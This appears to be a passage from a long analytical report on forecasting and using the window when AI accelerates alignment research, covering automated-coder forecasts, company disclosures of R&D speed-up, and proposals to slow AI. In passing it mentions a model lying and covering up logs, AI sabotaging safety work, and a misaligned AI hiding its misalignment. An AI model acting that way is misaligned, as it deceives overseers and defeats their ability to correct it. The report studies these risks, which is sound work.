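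Another method from Cunningham and colleagues suggests the bar may be harder to clear. Older estimates of the trade-off between better AI and more AI imply that one more point on the index helps roughly as much as running 15 to 30% more AI researchers. But adding AI researchers helps only in proportion to their share of the research, which the paper approximates by their share of research spending. If a point is equivalent to 30% more AI researchers, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running them for a point to clear the 15% bar. If it is equivalent to only 15% more, spending the whole budget on them would barely be enough. Companies don't publish this share, and the trade-off estimates date from 2023, so newer systems could change the answer.

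In a METR (2026) note on the work, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out an acceleration that is both long and rapid.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the same feedback, points out that AI can progress rapidly without each improvement amplifying the next. At r = 0.8, the acceleration isn't self-sustaining, yet efficiency doubles five times in 7.3 months. At the human pace of tripling once a year, five doublings would take more than three years.

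For a short window, the initial speed-up factor can therefore matter more than whether r is above or below 1. If the first doubling took three months instead of one, five doublings would take 12 months at r = 1.2 and 22 months at r = 0.8. Even the faster case would meet Cotra's minimum of six months, provided the gap spans at least five doublings.

Over several years, growth in the chip supply would matter more. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. This loop is slower than the one in software because companies have to raise money and build data centres. It could also weaken if power or capital runs short. But if it works, the bottlenecks that hold back AI research in the first year may not last five years, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress.

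## When the window opens, and whether it has opened

A planner who expects the window to last eight months still needs to know when it will open. The usefulness threshold is hard to observe directly because it depends on how much faster safety research goes with AI than without it. People therefore estimate the opening date indirectly, by forecasting an easier milestone, such as AI that can do all of a company's coding, by looking for signs that AI is taking over AI research, or by asking people who work at the AI companies.

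### Forecasting an automated coder

The AI Futures Project has used the automated coder more than any other milestone. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Each median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is 50% likely to have been reached.

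The main input was METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kokotajlo now thought this horizon was doubling every 4 months and Lifland thought every 4.5, down from their earlier estimates of 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at 4 months per doubling, this change alone brings his date forward by about six months.

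By August the group thought the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form it assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

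months until the automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder needs an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Changing one estimate at a time shows how much this result depends on each.

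| Estimate changed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift needed of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

All of these alternatives come from the AI Futures Project's own discussion. The project gets 3.5 months by adjusting the results of Anthropic's staff surveys, and 32 months from its full model. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of the range from a METR study. METR thinks the study understated the uplift because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The date is most sensitive to the present uplift, which sounds like the easiest of the three numbers to measure.

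The three methods gave similar dates, which somewhat encouraged the forecasters. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. Their forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the automated coder without showing that the forecast was wrong.

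Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast substantially in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which focused on a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody slows down substantially. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance before 2029.

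The biggest reason for the change was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or about 1.74). In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They estimated the new date in several ways.

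| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in how much each point of capability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
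| Keep only those runs of the AI Futures Model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Several of the methods behind these dates use Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it, so an error in either could shift those dates together. The last date also moves later if the model has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because fewer of the remaining runs accelerate as sharply. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors but doubt that any would overturn their main conclusion.

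### From an automated coder to useful alignment research

None of these forecasts gives the date when the window opens. An automated coder can do a company's software engineering, but alignment research also requires choosing questions, designing tests and judging what the results mean. If Leike is right that automating the engineering would let his group do far more research, AI might pass the usefulness threshold before anyone has a fully automated coder. If judgement is the main bottleneck, AI might pass it well after that.

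The running example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the automated coder arrives on 1 July 2028, in line with Kokotajlo's April median, and is one year of human-pace progress above the usefulness threshold for experimental alignment research. As before, progress runs at 4 times the human pace for the first two years of the gap and at 12 times for the other two. All the figures except the median are invented.

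| Event | Level, in years of human-pace progress | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes very useful for experimental alignment research | 0 | April 2028 |
| Automated coder | 1 | July 2028 |
| AI becomes very useful for conceptual alignment research | 3 | November 2028 |
| AI crosses the danger threshold | 4 | December 2028 |

A foundation that waited for the automated coder before spending its money would miss three of the window's eight months. If the coder instead arrived a year of progress at the human pace below the usefulness threshold, and progress from there also ran at 4 times that pace, the window would open in October, and a foundation that spent everything in July would be three months early. The foundation can't tell which of these situations it is in from even a careful forecast of when the coder will arrive.

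### What Cotra wants companies to disclose

AI companies hold most of the evidence that could improve such forecasts. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra worried that a company might see AI speeding up its research enormously and keep this secret, so that everyone else lost six months or a year of warning. She proposed several disclosures to prevent this.

Companies usually publish a model's benchmark scores when they release it. Cotra would prefer them to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing it. Publishing scores at release might be enough if companies also guaranteed that their internal models weren't far ahead of their public ones.

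She doesn't think benchmarks alone would get anyone to sound the alarm. AI systems reach top scores on each one, and then people build a harder one. When she gave the interview in late 2025, she wasn't confident that an AI with perfect scores on all existing benchmarks could threaten the world.

She therefore also wants to know how companies use AI. She would rather see the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed than the share of code that AI writes, which executives like to quote. Having humans approve everything limits how fast research can go, so her preferred measure would show how much authority a company has given to AI as well as how capable the AI is. She would like companies to survey their staff and to run randomised trials in which some teams get new tools earlier than others. She also wants them to report their most worrying incidents, such as a model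 that lied about something important and covered up the logs. If they could report it honestly without creating bad incentives, she would also want to know how they divide human and AI labour between safety and capabilities.

The best evidence would be a company making discoveries faster than it used to. Cotra calls this "a very late but also very clear signal" and says companies should definitely sound the alarm at that point.

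Companies have reasons to resist publishing this data. They don't want competitors to copy them if their research is going unusually fast, or investors to notice if it's going slowly. A third party could publish an industry-wide average instead, but there are so few leading companies that people might guess each one's figures. Wiblin suggested that companies might be more willing to report confidentially to a government agency. Cotra thought this would be better than nothing but a lot worse than publication, for two reasons. Nobody knows yet which indicators matter, so outside researchers need to analyse the data and argue about it, and an agency with 10 or even 50 staff couldn't do that quickly enough. Sounding the alarm also has to involve a society-wide conversation, as it did with COVID. She thought it would be very powerful if a well-known sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind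 Narayanan changed his mind after looking at the data, but he couldn't look at it if only officials had access.

### What the companies reported in 2026

AI companies have since published some of the information Cotra asked for. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning an AI that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, so this is close to the experimenter level of usefulness.

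OpenAI's later figures suggest that its intern is not very reliable. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), an account of the company's November follow-up, in October agents completed 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement might come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. The success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. This unevenness gave the November edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) its subtitle, "The jagged frontier".

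Anthropic's headline measure is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic put this at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. It used its own models to rate the work, so an error in how Claude judges its own contribution could affect the result. The share also doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If Claude led a quarter of the research but the rest went no faster, the company might gain little.

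Anthropic also estimated the speed-up from AI, describing it in its public risk report in August as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

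METR had access to the private version of the report when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, rounding can determine whether the company announces that it has crossed it.

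### METR's assessment, and a lower figure from OpenAI

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

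The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was only 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

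Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR is confident that the acceleration at Anthropic didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guesses that AI now accounts for most of that acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

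Anthropic could redact anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a stronger objection to Cotra's proposals than commercial secrecy, because a disclosure that warned the public might also bring the danger closer. But it applies mostly to the causes of a speed-up. A company could publish the size of the speed-up, or the share of code that no human reviews, without explaining how it achieved the speed-up.

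OpenAI's figures suggest a much smaller acceleration. According to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 1.17 times as fast. Yet in a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep their AI agents. If output is proportional to team size, each person produces about 1.7 times as much with the agents. The highest answer from Leike's informal poll a year earlier implied about 1.3, though that was at a different company.

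These results are compatible, because researchers can be far more productive while the whole company moves only slightly faster, if experiments or computing power hold it back. But the results might also differ because OpenAI and Anthropic really differ, or because the two comparisons use different baselines and different versions of the index.

### Asking people inside the companies

Insiders see unreleased models and unpublished results, so their opinions could be an earlier sign that the window has opened than any public measure. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though the company has obvious reasons to set an exciting target.

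In April the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to the claims of researchers at AI companies who expected automated research even sooner than it did. It reasoned that if nobody at these companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that it would happen by then, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence that it will. It didn't give the claims more weight because many other researchers expect a later date.

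The events of 2026 suggest that insiders were more accurate than many outsiders. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), the blogger thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, while Anthropic had already estimated at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. He wonders why people needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. His point is fair if METR's estimate is right, but METR got its data from Anthropic, so its report isn't a fully independent test of Anthropic's estimate.

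Staff surveys have their own problems. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it thought the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were poorly worded, and METR's previous research had found that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Later in the year, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR thought the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast. Using 12 instead of METR's figure in the formula for the window's length would make the window about one-sixth as long.

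The people who check the companies may also be close to them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one co-author of METR's assessment received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, and that METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. METR's updated policy would now require anyone who received such an offer to step aside. METR takes no money from the companies, but it still needs their permission to get access.

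### Has crunch time begun?

In a 2023 online discussion, one person claimed that humanity was "basically at crunch time now", because the next generation of models might be critical and there might be no later chance to avert extinction. Another replied that crunch time meant a period shortly before critical systems when alignment research would be much more productive, and that this period hadn't arrived. They partly meant different things by the phrase, but they also disagreed about the facts. The first person doubted that newer systems would ever make alignment research much more productive relative to the risk they added.

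In late 2026 the answer still depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition | Has it begun? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI has almost fully automated AI research at the leading company (Cotra's strict definition of crunch time) | No | Humans still set the priorities and have most of the key ideas |
| AI is starting to automate a lot of AI research (Cotra's looser description) | Probably, at least at Anthropic | METR attributes most of a roughly twofold acceleration to AI |
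| AI greatly speeds up safety research (the opening of the window) | Perhaps for known, measurable failures | Agents have fixed such failures in small models, but the companies' indicators don't measure the pace of safety research |
| Little time is left to prevent a catastrophe (the 2023 claim) | Disputed | It depends on when AI will become dangerous |

Evidence for the first answer comes from both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR learned that AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by assisting humans, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some said they developed ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. The blogger therandomarchivist writes in *2027* that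 OpenAI rated the successor High for AI self-improvement, which would mean it crossed one of the company's own thresholds, though that level is still far short of replacing the researchers.

Cotra now works at METR but didn't write its assessment. After reading it, she concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Research can accelerate dramatically long before AI does nearly all of it, so crossing that threshold doesn't mean crunch time has begun under her strict definition. But it is the kind of early warning she had asked for a year before. She has also said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but has called for far more concrete evidence.

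People would still disagree about how little time is left even if they all used the same terms. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, said, speaking for himself, that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Critics of the alarm point to OpenAI's modest figures. They add that recent gains came with huge increases in money and computing power that might not continue, and that AI's effects are sometimes harder to see in the real world than on simulated tests.

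The two companies' figures matter more the further away the threshold is. Suppose, for illustration, that it is one year away at the earlier pace. AI would reach it in about six months at Anthropic's 1.9 times that pace, and in about ten at OpenAI's 1.17 times. If it is three years away, AI would reach it in about 19 or 31 months. Both calculations assume that the pace stays constant, an assumption that Christiano and the AI Futures Project reject. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more data, and it isn't confident in its current view.

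In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He argues that a plan should work whether the crucial events come by then or later.

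## What work and delay are worth before and inside the window

Someone who doesn't know whether the window will open in 2027 or years later still has to decide whether to work on AI safety now or save money and effort for when AI can do more of the work. Companies and governments face a similar decision about when to slow AI down, because a slowdown is costly and they may accept only a limited amount of it.

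### When work on existential risk is worth most

The philosopher Toby Ord (2014) described the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His reason for waiting is "nearsightedness", meaning that people know less about a threat the further away it is. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that another risk was more important, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. They could have avoided the waste by working later, when they knew more.

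Other kinds of work are worth more when done early. Ord's first example is course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading in the wrong direction and correcting its course if so. Training and better organisation also pay off for longer if they come sooner. So does growth, or work that increases the labour available later. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or collapse.

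Some research also has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Extra workers can't shorten such a sequence much, so the work has to start early. Ord was least sure about this reason for starting early, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much. But he was writing when the median expert in one survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. With 25 years or more left, he suggested that people first build the movement and set its course, then gather flexible resources such as money and influence, and do most of the specialist technical work last.

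If AI might do most AI research within a year or two, the same reasoning favours technical work now. Researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, so they are less nearsighted than they were in 2014. There is also less time to benefit from growth. Money that earns 3% a year doubles in about 23 years but buys only 3% more labour after one year. Someone who expects the window to open in the 2040s should still find Ord's original advice persuasive.

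Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for early research that shows which risks are real or makes the field credible to other academics. A commenter on his essay went further, arguing that people learn things from concrete research that they wouldn't learn from any amount of planning, and that a movement can form around it. The commenter also claimed that people who start early do a larger fraction of the total work. Another replied that this advantage cancels out, because early workers solve the easy problems and leave only harder ones for everyone else.

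### Two models of research with AI

The forum essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two models of how human and AI work combine. In the multiplicative model, humans direct and judge the research that AI does, so the better they understand the problem, the more they get out of the same amount of AI labour. In the additive model, humans do some of the research, AI does the rest, and only the sum matters. People sometimes say that work done now hardly matters because most safety work will happen at crunch time. According to the essay, this assumes the additive model.

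Suppose 100 researchers work on safety for three years before the window opens, which gives 300 researcher-years. During a six-month window, a company then has AI labour equivalent to 10,000 researchers, or 5,000 researcher-years. In the additive model, the AI systems do more safety research than the humans did only if the company assigns more than 6% of that labour to safety.

If the early work also makes AI labour on safety 10% more productive, for instance because people know which questions to ask, it adds 500 researcher-years when all the AI labour goes to safety. That is more than the 300 the early work was worth directly. If only 6% of the AI labour goes to safety, the gain is 30, and it exceeds 300 only if the share is above 60%. Early work is therefore far more valuable under the multiplicative model only if companies use a lot of AI labour for safety or the early work raises productivity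 by much more than 10%.

The 2026 experiments suggest that each model fits some kinds of research. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human's idea, the agents did no better than those that chose their own direction, so human expertise didn't multiply their output on problems with a clear score. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were good at engineering but handled failed hypotheses badly, and a supervisor who understood the subject might have told them to start over. A commenter on the forum essay says language models are useful to them only on questions the commenter can almost answer alone, because otherwise the commenter can't spot a convincing wrong answer.

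Someone who accepts the multiplicative model might still not want to spend the time before the window becoming a better supervisor. Another commenter compared this with work on scalable oversight, methods such as monitoring and debate that let people supervise AI systems they couldn't otherwise check. Better oversight would let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe, which would help everyone's research, not just the supervisor's own. The essay's author replied that nobody can measure that risk. Expert estimates of the chance of doom range from nearly zero to 99%, and the author thinks estimating it properly would take the same fundamental research that oversight is supposed to make less urgent.

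The commenter expected experts to agree much more closely about a specific model, used in a specific way, after extensive testing. That seems right for a failure people know how to test for. But Bowkis and colleagues' argument about overall safety assessments supports the author, because testers may all share a mistaken assumption.

A commenter in the discussion also suggested a useful way to choose problems before crunch time. People could work on what must be solved before AI can safely speed up research, mainly oversight. They could work on problems that AI will be slow to help with, such as policy and very conceptual questions. Or they could look for hard problems that a few years of human work would turn into ones AI can easily continue. For this last kind, the commenter gave the example of the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit.

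### How much AI labour will go to safety

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra says that AI companies plan to use AI for safety but give no figures for what fraction of their AI or human labour will go to it. She thinks this is the most likely reason for the plan to fail, ahead of alignment being too hard. Her guess of 100 AI workers out of 100,000 is a 0.1% share, which in the invented example gives only 5 researcher-years of safety work during the whole window, compared with 300 from the humans beforehand.

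At that share, humans would do nearly all the safety research, so the claim that work done now is marginal would be wrong. Course setting can also still be valuable close to the window. Someone who persuaded the company to raise the share from 0.1% to 10% would add 495 researcher-years, more than the 100 researchers produced directly in three years.

It would be hard to force a company to do this. Wiblin suggested that companies might agree to use 50% of their computing power for safety so that none of them would fall behind. Cotra expected such a contract to run into antitrust law. A government could require the same thing, but it would have to decide what counts as safety research, and its auditors would need much more technical knowledge than regulators have now. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, list a policy that avoids some of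 this difficulty. It would reserve, say, 80% of computing power for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. Auditors can probably distinguish serving customers from research more easily than safety research from capabilities research, though the rule wouldn't guarantee that any of the 20% went to safety.

Cotra would like companies to gradually raise the share of their AI labour devoted to safety as AI improves. Large corporations find it hard to change direction suddenly, and a company that already devotes a tenth of its AI labour to safety would have to change less at crunch time than one that devotes almost none.

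### What to prepare in advance

More AI labour can't speed up everything. Factories still need time to make protective equipment, and US and Chinese officials would probably have to meet in person before agreeing to a deal, even if AI had drafted a good one. Theoretical research can also be hard to speed up when each insight depends on an earlier one. If 100 AI systems work in parallel, Cotra expects one of them to find the first step and all of them to start on the next, so a problem that needs three or four steps still takes a while.

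She therefore recommends that humans work now on things with long lead times, such as physical stockpiles and social consensus. For example, it can take years before people are familiar enough with the idea of a treaty to slow AI down that anyone would think to ask AI systems to work out the details. She also wants governments to remove the red tape that keeps them from using AI. Otherwise, she says, AI companies will move much faster than their regulators.

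Foundations have to prepare differently, because they may need to buy AI labour instead of hiring people. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that over 80% of her foundation's grant money went to salaries. She said that in a few years most of it might go to computing power or to paying AI companies to use their models. She suggested tracking this spending separately to see whether it was rising in line with what AI could do.

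The foundation might not be able to buy what it needs. A company far ahead of its competitors could keep its best models to itself, or charge a very high price because it could use the same chips to build better AI. Cotra expects companies to keep selling access at the start of crunch time, when she thinks the leaders will be within about a month of each other, but she is very uncertain about what happens after that.

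A foundation can protect itself against a rise in the price of AI labour by investing in assets that gain value when computing power does. It could own chips and rent them out until it needs them, or buy shares in companies such as Nvidia. Suppose it has $1 billion and the price of AI labour triples. If it had kept everything in cash, it could buy only a third of the labour it had planned. If it had put half into assets that also tripled in value, it would have $2 billion and could buy two-thirds. Such investments don't help if the leading company refuses to sell at any price, and a foundation that owns chips would still need a deal to run the latest models on them.

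Spending too early is also a risk. Wiblin imagined a foundation that spends $10 billion on AI labour after early signs of an intelligence explosion, but the explosion fizzles out and the foundation has nothing to show for the money. Carlsmith worries that people might similarly waste time by trying to automate safety research just before AI is good enough, when they could have done the same work far more efficiently with slightly better systems. But a foundation that waits for certainty could miss much of a six-month window. Cotra thinks this delay is most likely if AI becomes excellent at, for example, mathematics but remains poor at grantmaking, because the foundation's own staff wouldn't feel that anything had changed.

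### Slowing down now or later

Time before dangerous AI is useful for more than technical research. Stein-Perlman writes in *Slowing AI* that governments can use it to respond, and that companies, governments and researchers can use it to form more accurate beliefs about AI and act on them. The field can also gain people and influence.

Carlsmith argues that if people will accept only a limited amount of capability restraint, they should save it for inside the window, when AI can make radical improvements to safety. An earlier pause gives people less help from AI, while a pause after the danger threshold means working with systems that could already disempower humanity.

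The strength of this case depends on how much AI labour goes to safety. The table continues the invented example and compares six extra months before the window with six extra months inside it. In each case, the 100 human researchers contribute 50 researcher-years.

| Share of AI labour on safety | Six more months before the window | Six more months inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 researcher-years | 55 researcher-years |
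| 6% | 50 | 350 |
| 20% | 50 | 1,050 |
| 50% | 50 | 2,550 |

If 0.1% of AI labour goes to safety, it hardly matters when the delay comes. A company that asks others to wait until the window to slow down should therefore also be able to say how much AI labour it will devote to safety then. The table leaves out other reasons to prefer time inside the window, such as a clearer view of which problems are important.

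Carlsmith isn't sure that restraint is limited in this way. Slowing down early might make it easier to slow down later, because people would have practised coordinating, built some of the necessary infrastructure and made new policies politically possible. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a plan to race "to the brink of destruction" and brake at the last moment, because racing creates momentum and nobody knows whether the companies will brake in time. He finds no conclusive argument for concentrating restraint inside the window.

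Stein-Perlman mostly agrees with this counterpoint. He thinks slowing AI now largely doesn't use up the chance to slow it later, since a policy that works would make similar policies more likely. The main exception is a leading company's head start. If a company is six months ahead and spends four of those months on a slowdown before the window opens, it can slow down by only two months inside the window before a competitor catches up.

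A slowdown can use up this lead even if every company has to follow the same rule. A temporary ban on very large training runs would stop only the leaders and let the others catch up. Raising the price of computing power would slow everyone about equally, and making it harder for ideas to spread would mostly slow the companies behind the leaders. Stein-Perlman therefore recommends that people who want to slow AI now choose methods that preserve the leaders' advantage. If the leading companies are only a month apart, as Cotra expects at the start of crunch time, none of them has much of a lead to preserve, and slowing down for longer than that would require an agreement or a law.

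### Proposals to lengthen the window

Cotra would like to stretch crunch time from one year to ten or twenty, which could be done without a full pause. She expects that by default almost all AI labour will go into making AI more capable. In a full pause none of it would, and a company could choose any level in between. She imagines many small pauses and redirections, in which AI labour that would have built the next model goes to protection instead.

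In the invented example, moving labour from capabilities research to safety could also slow AI down. If progress slows in proportion to the labour moved, moving half would double the six-month window to a year and provide 5,000 researcher-years of AI work on safety. Moving 90% would lengthen the window tenfold, to five years, and provide 45,000. But if doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 40% faster, moving half would lengthen the window to just eight and a half months, and lengthening it tenfold would require moving 99%. Both cases assume that competitors do the same.

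Cotra thinks it may sometimes be worth letting AI become a little more capable during a slowdown, because a system might be much better at, say, defending against pandemics and still be nowhere near uncontrollable. She also admits that slowing down would be much less productive if AI systems sabotaged safety work and nobody could stop them, because humans would have to use the extra years without AI's help.

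AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, makes the most detailed proposal, "Plan A", which is a recommendation, not a forecast. Under the plan, the US and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". AI research becomes public, other companies and countries catch up, and AI advances until the mid-2030s, when it outperforms the best human experts. Developers then pause at that level for as long as it takes to solve alignment.

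Kokotajlo thinks a few months wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. A capable misaligned AI might hide its misalignment, so developers can't simply fix each failure as it appears. They might have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and retrain a system with a different design. He told Rodriguez that even a decade probably wouldn't be enough if humans did the research alone. But he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times faster than humans. His argument for a long delay therefore depends on AI help during the delay, as Carlsmith's does.

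Delay could also make things worse if the agreement broke down. The world would keep building chips during the slowdown, so companies that went back to racing might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as before. If progress sped up in proportion, a tenfold increase would shrink the six-month window in the example to about 18 days. If instead each doubling of computing power made progress 40% faster, the window would last just under two months. Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement if it collapses, but this would have to happen just when the countries trusted each other least.

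Commenters on the announcement disagreed about whether controlling data centres would gain the promised time. One argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A's openness would then spread the algorithm everywhere. Another pointed out that the plan also tries to slow algorithmic progress. A contributor to the project preferred to restrict the chip supply much more heavily, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios and would leave less computing power for a later race. The project also includes a longer international halt, "Plan S", and one of Plan A's authors conceded that Plan S might be better.

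*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made a much more modest proposal in September. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had become convinced that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up, though he isn't asking for a halt. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face break-in persuaded him. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if people used the time to advance alignment.

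Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers could learn a lot from today's models even without much AI labour. Extra time before the window would then be worth more than the table above suggests, because the table measures only how much work people do, not how much they learn from each year of it.

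| Proposal | Extra time | How |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 9 to 19 years | Use AI labour for protection and let capability rise slowly |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | About 10 years | Verified agreement between the US and China, with a pause at expert level |
| Amodei | 1 to 2 years | Outside evaluators, then coordination between companies and between governments |

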